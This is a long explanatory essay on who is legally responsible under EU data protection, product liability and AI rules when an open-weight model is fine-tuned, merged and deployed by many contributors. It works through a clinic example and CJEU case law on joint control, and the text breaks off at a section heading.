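# Who is legally responsible for an open-weight AI model built by many contributors

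## How open-weight models are built from one another, and which laws apply

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine what it does, anyone can download, run and change. Many of these models are composite. One organisation trains the original, others adapt it, someone merges the adapted versions, and a business builds a product on the result. If that product reveals somebody's medical history or injures a user, several people and companies have contributed to it, often without ever having been in contact. EU rules on personal data, defective products and AI could apply to any of them, and the contributors also share their work under licences. None of those rules mentions model merging by name, so who is responsible depends on how well existing legal categories fit a model built in this unusual way.

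### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model, the kind behind chatbots, predicts text piece by piece. Software turns the input into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by, and a model with "8 billion parameters" has about 8 billion of them. A training program sets the weights automatically. The developer starts with random values and runs the program over a very large body of text, and after each batch the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next piece more likely. The result is a large file of numbers, with no index for looking up the training text, and a small file that describes how to arrange the numbers.

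"Open-weight" therefore implies less access than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that open source traditionally means public code, data and methods, while many supposedly open AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Someone who downloads the weights usually cannot check what data the model was trained on. The developer also cannot withdraw a release, because downloaded copies keep working after the original page is taken down.

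Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, and the person who does it publishes a complete new file as large as the original. The changes are often tiny. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for working out which models descend from which, compares samples of weights from one popular fine-tune and its base, Llama 2. Their similarity was 0.9998, where 1 means the two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Small changes can still alter behaviour a great deal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how earlier researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples.

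A cheaper method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a model's file consists of large tables of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, holds about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of adjusting all of them, LoRA trains two thin tables, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and multiplies them to get a full-sized table of corrections. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the original. People commonly share language-model fine-tunes in this form, according to *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026).

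An adapter file contains only its maker's corrections and does nothing without the base model. But anyone can fold it into the base model by adding the corrections to the base weights once and saving the sum as a single, ordinary set of weights. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes this step and reports that the folded models behaved like the originals.

### Merging

Merging combines several fine-tuned models by arithmetic alone. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, set out the basic recipe: subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, which leaves only the changes, then scale the changes and add them back to the base. With several fine-tunes, each with its own scaling factor λ, the formula is

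merged = base + Σ λᵢ × (fine-tuneᵢ − base)

where Σ means "add up over all the fine-tunes". Consider a single weight. In the base model its value is 0.50. One fine-tune has moved it to 0.58, a change of +0.08, and another has moved it to 0.46, a change of −0.04. The person doing the merge sets both λs to 0.5, so the new value is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52. A computer does the same for each of the other weights, and that is the whole operation.

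Fine-tunes with values of 0.54 and 0.50 would also have produced the merged weight of 0.52, and so could one person's fine-tune. The 0.52 has no separable portion that belongs to one contributor, and neither do the other 8 billion weights. An engineer can unbolt a faulty brake from a car and trace it to a supplier, but a merge of this kind has no such parts. Even the base developer's share is hard to identify. Because the two λs here add up to 1, the base value cancels and 0.52 is the midpoint of 0.58 and 0.46, yet both of those values were fine-tuned from the base developer's 0.50.

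Some merges keep the parents' weights intact. The "passthrough" method, which *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) uses, stacks whole layers from different models without changing their weights, so the origin of each block can be identified. Even after averaging, an investigator who already has the parent models can often work out the proportions. A single weight isn't enough to determine them, but the same few λs (or a few per layer) apply to a huge number of weights, which gives far more equations than unknowns. Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on Monarch-7B, a merge whose maker had published its shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The calculation requires the right list of candidate parents. When they left out the true parent of a related model, it gave a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. Even a correct share shows only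 how the models were combined, not which of the merged model's sentences a particular fine-tune is to blame for.

A merge operator needs very little to do this, which will matter legally. Merging involves no further training, so it takes little computing, and the operator never has to see the data behind the fine-tunes. Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found 427 fine-tunes compatible with theirs. Adding strangers' changes to their own models raised the average score on four language tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain was modest, but they did not have to ask the strangers for anything. The one firm requirement is that the models be fine-tunes of the same base. *Model Merging* (2026) treats arbitrary combinations as unworkable and uses only such models, so an ordinary merge has one base developer behind all of its branches.

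### How many models have parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. By July 2026 the site held about 2.9 million, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. The best recent breakdown by type comes from Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, who collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found that 750,495 of them, about 29%, named a parent. After cleaning the data they counted these types, some of which overlap:

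| Type of derived model | Number recorded |
|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Quantized copies (same weights, stored less precisely to save memory) | 124,908 |
| Merges | 14,455 |

Merges are thus about 2% of the family network that Wei and colleagues mapped. All of these figures are probably too low, because uploaders fill in the records themselves and Hugging Face does not check them. Earlier research cited by Bin Adil and Aamir found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent, though some of those are originals. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were blank. They trained a program to predict the missing entries, which raised the number of chains of descent they could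 follow by method from 31,795 to 131,788. Many merges that had looked like isolated events turned out to be steps in longer chains. The added entries are predictions, but a fourfold rise is hard to attribute to error alone. Uploaders who do name a parent sometimes name the wrong one. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compared the weights directly and found several doubtful cases.

Model family trees are mostly broad and shallow, with a few very deep branches. Laufer and colleagues describe a fairly small tree that grew from a model in IBM's Granite series. It has 147 models over five generations, and only two of the base model's eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own. They also found models nearly 40 generations from their root. To get that number, they had to count only the first-listed parent of each merge, so these models may have other ancestors outside that line.

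One base can have a great many descendants. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, in March. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, raised the count to 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Many derived models are probably little used, since about half of everything on the site has fewer than 200 downloads. But independent developers' models accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, so a claimant who traces a model back through the ones it was built from may well arrive at a private individual listed under a username.

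### A worked example

Suppose a company, the base developer, trains a base model with 8 billion weights and releases it for anyone to download. A clinic fine-tunes the model on several years of letters about its patients so that it will draft such letters well, then uploads the complete new set of weights for other clinics to use. Separately, a hobbyist trains and uploads an adapter that makes the base model a warm and talkative companion. The clinic and the hobbyist are both fine-tune uploaders, and neither knows of the other.

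A merge operator finds both files and wants a model that is medically fluent and kind, so the operator folds the adapter into the base and merges the two with each λ set to 0.5. The operator has never seen a patient letter. An app company then downloads the merge from the hosting site, adds an interface and offers it to the public for health advice, which makes the company the deployer.

A stranger asks the app an ordinary question and receives the name and diagnosis of one of the clinic's patients. Another user asks how much of a medicine to take, follows the answer and is injured.

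The leak very likely comes from the clinic's letters through memorisation, in which a model's weights retain some of the training text in a form that people can extract. The source of the dosage error is less clear. It could equally be the base model's original training text, an unusual prescription in the letters, an adapter that taught the model to reassure people, the choice of λ, or the app company's decision to use a half-companion model for medical purposes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the general problem that those who modify a model may lack the information they need to spot its risks, while its original developer cannot foresee every modification. Each of the five can therefore say, with some justification, that somebody else was better placed to prevent the harm.

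### Four sets of rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Processing includes collecting, storing and disclosing such data and, as Williams and colleagues note, training or fine-tuning a model on it. Most duties fall on the controller, who determines why and how the data is processed. A processor, such as a cloud company that stores the clinic's files, handles data for a controller and on its instructions. National data protection authorities can investigate, order a controller to stop, and impose fines. The patient can complain to an authority and sue for compensation.

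The EU Product Liability Directive (PLD) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. Products are movable things, and the directive expressly includes software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the PLD into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The example assumes that the merged model and the app both do. No regulator enforces the PLD, so the injured user has to sue in a national court and prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive gives the user some help where the technology makes proof very hard. It covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone, so the patient would normally rely on the GDPR for that.

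The AI Act regulates who may put AI on the EU market and on what conditions. Providers of general-purpose models, which are broadly capable models like the base model here, must supply documentation. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test and secure it. Finished AI systems, such as the app, are subject to other rules, which are stricter for more dangerous uses. The European Commission enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most systems. Anyone may report a suspected breach to a national authority, but the Act does not give the patient or the injured user a right to compensation.

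A licence is a rights holder's permission to copy, change and pass on a work, generally with conditions attached. Özcan and colleagues explain that standard software licences such as MIT and Apache deal mainly with copyright and redistribution. These licences also disclaim liability. Some model licences go further. Google's terms for its Gemma models forbid certain uses and, as Laufer and colleagues quote them, require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. However, licences often become less restrictive from one model to the models derived from it. Ordinarily, only the licensor can enforce such conditions, by suing for breach of contract or copyright infringement, and patients and injured users are not parties to the licence.

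### Four positions on who answers

One view is that each contributor is responsible for its own stage, so the clinic is responsible for training on the letters, the merge operator for the merge, and the app company for offering the result as health advice. Another would treat the contributors as joint controllers because they together determined why and how the model processes personal data, and the patient could then claim in full from any of them. A third, based on product law, is that the last person to change the model substantially becomes its manufacturer and is responsible for the dosage. A fourth is that the licences should settle the matter, because each contributor released its weights on stated terms and whoever built on them accepted those terms.

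## The case that each contributor answers for its own stage

In a composite model, the base developer, the clinic, the hobbyist and the app company each choose their own data or purpose without needing the others' approval. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the base developer cannot see or stop what that person does with them. The argument for separate responsibility is that legal duties should fall on whoever can carry them out, so each contributor should answer only for what it chose.

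Data protection law fits this view best, because the GDPR ties most duties to control. The standard account of who has control is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how those authorities read the law.

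### Control, one operation at a time

The EDPB assigns roles separately for each operation on personal data, so one company can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another. Parties that handle the same data one after another, each with its own purpose and means, are "successive independent controllers". A travel agency sends customers' names to an airline and a hotel. Each of the three uses the names for its own business, so each is a separate controller. If they later set up a shared booking platform and agree what data to store and who may see it, they become joint controllers, but only for what happens on the platform. The clinic and the hobbyist have far less to do with each other than the agency and the airline do.

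The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the same idea to AI development. If one organisation collects text from the web and another later trains a model on that dataset, each is in principle responsible for its own processing, and the collector isn't responsible for the re-use. This section's position is very nearly the same, with the clinic as the collector and weights as the dataset. The analogy is imperfect because the guidelines don't deal with an organisation's own records, such as the clinic's letters, and because it is much easier to see that a dataset contains personal data than that weights do. The July text was also only a draft, open for public comment until 30 October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*.

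### Why an uploader is rarely a processor

A contributor might accept that the GDPR applies and still claim to be only a processor, which has fewer duties. That claim depends on who decided the purpose of the processing and what the EDPB calls its "essential means", which are which data to process, whose data it is, how long to keep it and who may have access. A controller has to decide these things, but it can leave non-essential means to a processor. These are practical matters, such as the choice of software or detailed security measures. For example, when an employer tells a payroll firm whom to pay, how much and how long to keep the records, the firm can choose its own software and remain a processor.

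The controller's instructions matter because the GDPR requires a lawful basis for all processing of personal data, and a processor relies on the controller's. If a processor goes beyond its instructions and starts to pursue its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that processing and an authority can penalise it. The GDPR also requires a binding written contract between the two. The EDPB accepts that the relationship can exist without a contract, although this breaches the rules. But there must be a controller on whose behalf the processor acts.

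In the running example, nobody uploaded anything on behalf of such a controller. The clinic chose the letters and the patients and, by uploading the weights, decided to let anyone have them indefinitely. A licence from the base developer doesn't change this, because it may forbid certain uses but doesn't require the clinic to do anything on the developer's behalf.

The merge operator is harder to classify. It chose λ, the scaling factor for each fine-tune, which looks like a technical setting and so like a non-essential means. Even if it is, the operator isn't a processor, because nobody took the essential decisions and left the rest to it. It's also doubtful that λ is purely technical. According to the EDPB, someone who outsources processing can become a controller by adjusting a service's parameters in a way that affects whose data is processed. If the operator had set the clinic's λ to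 0, the merge would have contained nothing from the letters.

Never having seen a letter does not help the operator either. The EDPB says that a controller needs no access to the data, and that someone who wrongly believes they are handling no personal data is still a controller. The operator's better defence is that the weights contain no personal data, which is disputed. If they contain none, merging them is not processing of personal data, and the operator has no role under the GDPR.

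### The Swedish study of fine-tuning

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, has applied these rules to fine-tuning. *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* ("Responsibility roles under the GDPR when fine-tuning AI applications", 2026) came out of a three-month pilot that spring, in which IMY's specialists in law, AI and security gave free spoken guidance to one company, Eggsplain. Eggsplain supplies servers and runs an app store of AI applications, which it builds on other companies' models, some of which it may fine-tune first. The report is therefore legal reasoning about variations on one business, not the outcome of an investigation or a complaint.

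IMY distinguished four scenarios:

| What the provider does | Who decides why and how | Provider's usual role | Customer's usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies another company's application without fine-tuning it | Customer, for its own use | None | Controller |
| Fine-tunes on its own initiative, for customers in general | Provider | Controller for the fine-tuning | None in the fine-tuning |
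| Fine-tunes to one customer's order | Customer | Processor | Controller |
| Develops the application further together with the customer | Both | Joint controller | Joint controller |

These roles apply only where the work involves personal data. When a provider fine-tunes a model to order, the customer sets the purpose, chooses or supplies the training data and says what the model should be good at. The provider can still pick the tools, the working method and some technical settings. In the joint scenario, both parties must help decide why and how the data is used, and a shared commercial interest is not enough. Roles can also change. If the parties to a made-to-order project later agree to develop the model further together, IMY would assess the later work separately.

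The same goes for use of the finished application, where the customer is normally the controller because it decides what to use the application for and what to do with the answers, which may contain personal data. The provider has a role only if it also handles personal data, for example by running the servers.

The own-initiative scenario fits the clinic well, because the clinic decided to fine-tune, chose the data and offered the result to others. IMY's reasoning doesn't depend on the clinic having a contract with any of them. If the clinic had paid an engineer's firm to train the model to its specifications, the firm would have been the clinic's processor. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch found nothing surprising in the study, but questioned whether anyone can draw such precise distinctions in real projects. It also pointed out that IMY did not cover the legal basis for the processing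 or the rights of the people in the data.

### What developers told the UK regulator

The fullest public argument about this position took place in Britain, where data protection law still uses the GDPR's concepts of controller and processor. In August 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) set out its provisional views in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. It described a spectrum from "closed-access" models, which a developer typically keeps on its own servers and offers as a service, to "open-access" models, whose weights or other essential parts anyone can obtain and modify.

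The ICO thought the developer and the customer of a closed model were likely to be joint controllers. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the safety measures, and those choices partly determine what happens when the customer uses the model. The customer often can't examine those choices, let alone change them. People who modify an open model on their own computers probably set their purposes independently of the original developer, so the ICO thought they might well be separate controllers. That supports separate responsibility for the clinic and the hobbyist.

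The consultation drew 16 responses from organisations, five of them from the technology sector. According to the ICO's summary, developers accepted that they are controllers while they build a model but not while others use it. Most of the sector said developers are processors at that stage. Some argued that a customer who fine-tunes a model has an entirely separate purpose and is a separate controller. One trade body warned that the stronger party in a joint arrangement could push its duties onto the weaker one.

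*Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024), by the think tank Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), gives the most developed version of the argument. In its example, Developer A trains a language model on public data and licenses it to Deployer B, who took no part in the training and has no access to the data. B then fine-tunes the model or builds it into a product. CIPL calls this "sequential, separate controllership". Controllership depends on who controls the processing at each point, so B's ignorance of how A built the model makes no difference. CIPL also asked the UK Information Commissioner's Office not to presume separate control for open models or joint control for closed ones. On that view, making a model's weights downloadable doesn't by itself settle who is responsible for what.

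Joint controllers must agree openly on who will do what, and CIPL doubts that developers and deployers can always do this. It would be far harder with open weights, since Alibaba would have to reach an agreement with the makers of all the Qwen derivatives, many of whom it knows only by username. This is a good reason for lawmakers to prefer separate responsibility, but a weaker argument that current law already provides for it, because joint control depends on the facts, whether or not anyone has made an agreement.

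The ICO kept its position, replying that joint controllers don't have to share responsibility equally or for everything. It also rejected some respondents' claim that a developer who uses a customer's data to improve its own models is only a processor because the customer benefits too. A developer that processes data for its own purposes is a controller, even if others benefit. By the same reasoning, uploading something useful to other clinics did not make the clinic their processor.

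### Who would answer for the leak

On this position, the patient has clear claims against both the clinic and the app company. The clinic trained a model on the letters and published the weights. It held the letters in order to treat people, and training a model is a separate purpose that needs its own justification. The app company chose to use this model to answer the public's health questions, so it is the controller when the app discloses the diagnosis. The ICO gives a similar example, in which a company that combines someone else's base model with other AI systems to build a public search application is the sole controller for that step.

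The hobbyist has no role if the adapter's training text mentions no real people, and the merge operator's role depends on the disputed status of weights. The base developer never had the letters, so it owes this patient nothing. It would still answer for its own training text, and its lack of control after a download would be a poor excuse. The ICO reasons that publishing a model that contains personal data is itself processing, which must be lawful and fair. Since nobody can recall the weights, the developer has to deal with the risk before release, by removing the data if possible or limiting access.

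Under this arrangement, to get the diagnosis out of circulation, the patient would have to pursue the clinic, the merge operator, the app company and anyone else who holds a copy, one by one. This is because downloaded copies keep working.

The injured user gains little from this. IMY stresses that roles under the GDPR are separate from liability under contracts or other laws, so being the controller for a set of letters doesn't make the clinic liable for a wrong dose. The stage-by-stage principle could be extended to injuries, but the user would have to show which contributor's stage the fault occurred in.

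### Limits that later contributors inherit

Dividing responsibility by stage works less well when one stage causes a harm that appears in another. In the example, the leaked diagnosis could instead have come from web text that the base developer collected, since IMY notes that a fine-tuned model may reproduce data from its base model's original training. The app company would then have disclosed a diagnosis from text it didn't choose and probably couldn't look up, while the base developer that chose the text had nothing to do with the app. The ICO suspects joint control in closed models for a similar reason, which partly applies to open-weight models because people who download a model can change it but can't tell from the download what went into it.

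CIPL argues that even an unsophisticated deployer can test a model for its intended use, and that a deployer that neglects its own duties can't shift them to the developer. That seems right for a company selling health advice, but it is harder to apply to someone merging models alone at home. Even a careful test may also miss a failure that affects one patient in thousands.

The official guidance also addresses simpler situations than this one. Most of IMY's analysis concerns a known provider and a customer who could put their arrangement in writing, and none of its scenarios involves an anonymous upload or a merge. Even within one company, the arrangement can be more complicated. In *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*, published by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, Anahita Valakche of Microsoft said that her company often fine-tunes several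 models and combines them into different systems, and that guidance shouldn't assume a single provider and a single deployer. The European Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In June the IAPP expected a draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year, according to its *A view from Brussels*.

The most serious difficulty for this position comes from the guidelines it relies on. The EDPB warns that operations which look disconnected at "micro-level" may, at "macro-level", form one set with a joint purpose and jointly defined means. Training on letters, averaging weights and running an app have different immediate aims, but the clinic uploaded its weights so that others could build medical tools with them, and the merge operator and the app company did so. The EU's highest court has read joint control broadly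 enough for an authority to ask whether those decisions should be considered together.

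## The case that the contributors are joint controllers

The case for shared responsibility rests on five rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts. The Court has found joint control where one party never saw the data, and has held that the parties need no agreement. The clinic, the merge operator and the app company could therefore have jointly determined the purposes and means of processing even though they have never communicated. The first three rulings interpreted the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the definition of a controller hardly changed and the Court still relies on them.

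### Influence without access to the data

The earliest of the five is the CJEU's *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018). Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, had a fan page on Facebook. When people opened the page, Facebook placed cookies on their devices, each with a unique code that stayed active for two years. Facebook used the data to improve its advertising and gave the company anonymous statistics about its visitors. Neither told the visitors. The regional data protection authority ordered the company to take the page down, and the company replied that the authority should have acted against Facebook instead. All three German courts that considered the case thought the company wasn't the controller, though the last had enough doubt to ask the CJEU.

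The CJEU held that the company and Facebook were joint controllers, even though the company received only anonymous figures and used a platform somebody else had built. Merely using a social network doesn't make someone a controller, but creating the page let Facebook place cookies, even on the devices of people with no Facebook account. The company could also use Facebook's filters to choose what the statistics would cover and which categories of people they would draw on. By doing so, it took part in determining the purposes and means of the processing. The Court added that joint responsibility need not be equal, because parties can be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

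Five weeks later the CJEU went further in *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), which concerned Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland. Members who preached door to door took notes about the people they met, including names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances, to help them on later visits. The religious community argued that it didn't require anyone to take notes and didn't know what the notes contained or who had made them. However, it used maps to divide areas between preachers, kept records about the preachers and had published guidance on note-taking in a magazine.

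The Court held that someone who influences processing for their own purposes, and so takes part in determining its purposes and means, can be a controller without giving written instructions. The community organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, and the notes helped it to spread its faith. This made it a joint controller with its members, subject to the Finnish court's final check of the facts.

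The same ruling prevents a merge operator working alone at home from relying on the exemption in EU data protection law for purely personal or household activity. The CJEU held that the exemption doesn't cover an activity meant to make data accessible to an unrestricted number of people, and uploading weights to a public site is meant to do that.

### Joint decisions without an agreement

The parties in the CJEU's *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras prie Sveikatos apsaugos ministerijos* (2023) had a looser connection than Facebook and the fan page owners it had contracts with, or the preachers and the community they belonged to. In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister told the National Public Health Centre to obtain an IT system for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. A person claiming to represent the centre told a software company by email that the centre had selected it to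 build an app, and the centre's staff then emailed the company about the questions the app should include. The app was available from 4 April to 26 May, and 3,802 people entered details such as their addresses and personal identification numbers.

The centre never signed a contract or acquired the app and, according to the Lithuanian court, never authorised its release. It later abandoned the purchase for lack of money. Lithuania's data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre said the company was the only controller, while the company said it was only a processor acting for the centre.

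The CJEU held that the centre could be a controller without processing any data itself. It had commissioned the app for its own aim, managing the pandemic, and had taken an active part in choosing the app's questions. It would avoid responsibility for the public release only if it had expressly objected beforehand. The Court also held that joint control can come from a common decision or from "converging decisions", meaning separate decisions that complement each other so that each has a tangible impact on the purposes and means of the processing. The parties don't need an agreement with each other, but each must qualify as a controller in its own right.

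Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads this judgment as the first on legal responsibility for AI tools by the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases. The judgment never mentions AI, and "AI tool" is a generous description of the app involved, which put questions to people in quarantine. But the idea of converging decisions suits open-weight models, because their contributors seldom plan together and constantly build on each other's earlier decisions.

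### Where joint control stops

Fashion ID, an online clothing shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button made each visitor's browser send Facebook the visitor's IP address and some technical data, whether or not the visitor clicked it or had a Facebook account. A consumer association sued the shop, which argued that it had no influence over what the browser sent or what Facebook did with the data.

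In *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019), the CJEU considered each data-processing operation separately. An online shop had embedded Facebook's Like button on its website, and the Court held that the shop and Facebook jointly controlled the collection of visitors' data and its transmission to Facebook. Neither operation would have happened without the button, and both companies benefited, since Facebook got data and the shop got publicity on Facebook. But the shop wasn't a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in that. In general, a party is not a joint controller for earlier or later operations in a chain if it doesn't determine their purposes or means, although national law may make it liable on some other ground.

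The Court applied the same limit to a body that writes rules for others. IAB Europe, an online advertising industry association, drew up a framework for recording whether internet users consent to the use of their data. Its members store each user's choices as a coded string and pass it to advertisers. IAB Europe had no direct access to the data its members handled. In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the CJEU nevertheless classed it as a joint controller, provided that it did in fact influence the processing for its own purposes and so determined the purposes and means with its members. The framework contained binding technical rules and detailed arrangements for storing and sharing the data. As the National Law Review noted, IAB Europe could also suspend or exclude members that broke the rules. But its joint control did not automatically extend to what websites and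 others later did with the users' choices, such as targeting advertisements.

Taken together, the rulings suggest that two parties are joint controllers of a particular operation on personal data if:

1. each of them influences that operation for purposes of its own; and
2. through that influence, each has a tangible effect on its purposes and means, whether they decide together or make separate decisions that complement each other.

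Neither party needs to have seen the data or signed anything to be a joint controller, and their shares of responsibility can differ. They are joint controllers only for that operation.

### The running example, pair by pair

None of the five rulings concerned a chain of AI models, so applying them to the clinic and the others is an inference. That inference also depends on the disputed assumption that the weights contain personal data from the letters.

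**The base developer and the clinic.** These two might be joint controllers for the fine-tuning on patient letters. The base developer made the fine-tuning possible and probably benefits when others build on its model. Facebook was in a similar position in the CJEU case *Fashion ID* because it supplied a tool that others used. But that tool was a button that sent visitors' data to Facebook, whereas the base developer received nothing from the clinic and did not help choose the letters.

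An Advocate General's non-binding opinion to the CJEU in the Lithuanian case also helps the developer. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU's Advocate General Issues Opinion on Concept of Controller*, the Advocate General thought that initiating the development of a data-collection tool or defining its parameters isn't enough to make someone a controller, because the influence "must relate to the processing of personal data itself". The Court was stricter with the centre in asking only whether it had objected to the release, whereas the Advocate General would have required it to have agreed, at least implicitly. But the Court still relied on the centre's part in shaping an app that the centre expected to collect personal data.

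A developer that has only published a general-purpose model therefore probably doesn't meet the test. A licence that forbids some uses doesn't change this, because it isn't comparable to IAB Europe's detailed rules on how to store and share particular data. The answer could be different if the developer ran a programme for hospitals, encouraged them to train on patient letters and advised them which letters to select, because its role would then be much more like that of the religious community in Finland.

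The case for joint control is strongest for **the clinic and the merge operator**, and the operation they share is publishing the merged weights. The clinic chose whose letters to train on and released the result for others to build with. The operator used λ to set how much of the clinic's changes to keep, then put the merge online. If either had decided differently, nobody could have downloaded a merge with traces of the letters in it. Their aims also overlap, since both wanted a good medical model to be freely available. The operator's λ is rather like the filters on the fan page, which also affected whose data was used.

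On the other hand, the clinic had finished its work before the operator became involved. The Lithuanian centre commissioned a particular app and its staff discussed the questions with the company that made it, while the clinic has never heard of this merge. A court could easily treat the upload and the merge as successive operations with separate controllers. The patient could answer that the centre hadn't authorised the app's release either, and that the clinic went further than the centre by inviting anyone to re-use its weights. It would be strange if an open invitation created less responsibility than failing to object to one company's plans. But the CJEU considered the lack of an objection only after finding that the centre had influenced that specific app, and the patient would struggle to show that the clinic influenced the merge.

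A more modest claim is that the clinic and the operator jointly controlled the download. In *Fashion ID* the shared operation was passing data from one party to the other, and a download also needs one party to offer the file and another to fetch it. Both benefit, because the clinic's work reaches more people and the operator gets one of the two models it merges. The clinic would then share responsibility for the operator getting a copy, but not for what the operator did with it. One weakness in the analogy is that a website with a "Like" button sends data automatically under a set-up that both companies have accepted, while the clinic published its weights without knowing who would download them.

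**The merge operator and the app company.** The same argument applies to the app company's download of the merge. But the patient's main complaint is that the app gave a stranger the diagnosis, and it is hard to call the merge operator a joint controller of that disclosure. The app company decided to offer health advice to the public and could have tested the model or filtered its answers. The operator affected what the model could reveal but had no say in who would use it or for what. If affecting what a model can reveal were enough for joint control, everyone who uploads a model would become a controller of every later use of it, even uses they never thought of.

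The app company and the operator would be much closer to joint control if they worked together, for example if the company reported bad answers and the operator responded by adjusting λ and publishing a new version for the company. That would resemble the joint development for which the Swedish authority expected shared control.

The hobbyist doesn't belong in any of these pairs with respect to the letters, having made no decision about them. The hosting site's position depends largely on *Russmedia*, another CJEU ruling, which concerned an online marketplace.

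Joint control also doesn't pass from one pair of contributors to the next. Suppose the clinic and the operator jointly control the publication of the merge, and the operator and the app company jointly control its download. The clinic and the app company are still not joint controllers with each other, because the clinic took no part in the download and the app company took no part in the publication. The rulings therefore support overlapping responsibility between contributors who took part in the same operation, rather than a single group who all answer for everything the finished model does.

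### What joint controllers would have to arrange

Under Article 26 of the GDPR, joint controllers must decide openly which of them will carry out which duties, in particular who informs the people whose data they process and who deals with those people's requests. They do this in an arrangement between them, which can name a contact point, and they must make the essence of it available to the people concerned. Whatever the arrangement provides, Article 26(3) allows those people to exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers. The patient could therefore ask either the clinic or the merge operator to erase the diagnosis from the published merge, and neither could turn the request away as the other's business. (Compensation has its own rules, in Article 82.)

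Having to find only one contributor helps a great deal when someone has a list of usernames to work from. But that contributor may be unable to do what the patient wants. The clinic can delete its own upload, but it can't take down the merge because it has no access to the operator's account.

*Fashion ID* gives some guidance on how to divide the duties. The shop had to inform visitors and obtain any necessary consent because their visit to its website triggered the processing, and the CJEU thought that leaving consent to Facebook would be too late. By the same logic, the clinic should inform the patients and obtain any necessary consent, since it acts first and is the only contributor that knows who they are. The Court also required each joint controller to have its own legitimate interest where they rely on that justification, so the merge operator could not simply rely on the clinic's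 reasons for using the letters, as a processor could. Data about health also needs a further justification under the GDPR.

Strangers on a hosting site can't easily make such an arrangement. The operator may find the clinic's weights two years after the upload, and the clinic won't normally know who has downloaded them unless it requires people to identify themselves first. The operator can see whose page the file is on, but the page may show only a username. A merge of five models trained on personal data could require five arrangements, and anyone who merged the resulting model again would need more.

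Standard terms might solve part of this. Wirtschaftsakademie had accepted Facebook's conditions without being able to negotiate them, and the clinic could similarly publish its weights under terms that name a contact point and require anyone who reuses the weights to pass on patients' requests. Common software licences such as MIT and Apache don't include such terms, and even good terms wouldn't help if the person who accepted them later ignored the clinic's emails.

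Not having an arrangement is no defence. The CJEU held in the Lithuanian case that joint controllers have a duty to make one, and that they are joint controllers whether or not they do. Strangers who meet the test would therefore be in breach as soon as they became joint controllers, quite possibly without realising it. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. In practice a lone merge operator is less likely to be fined, because the same judgment limits fines to intentional or negligent breaches, and the GDPR's preamble suggests a reprimand instead where a fine would disproportionately burden a private individual.

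### The reply from *Fashion ID*

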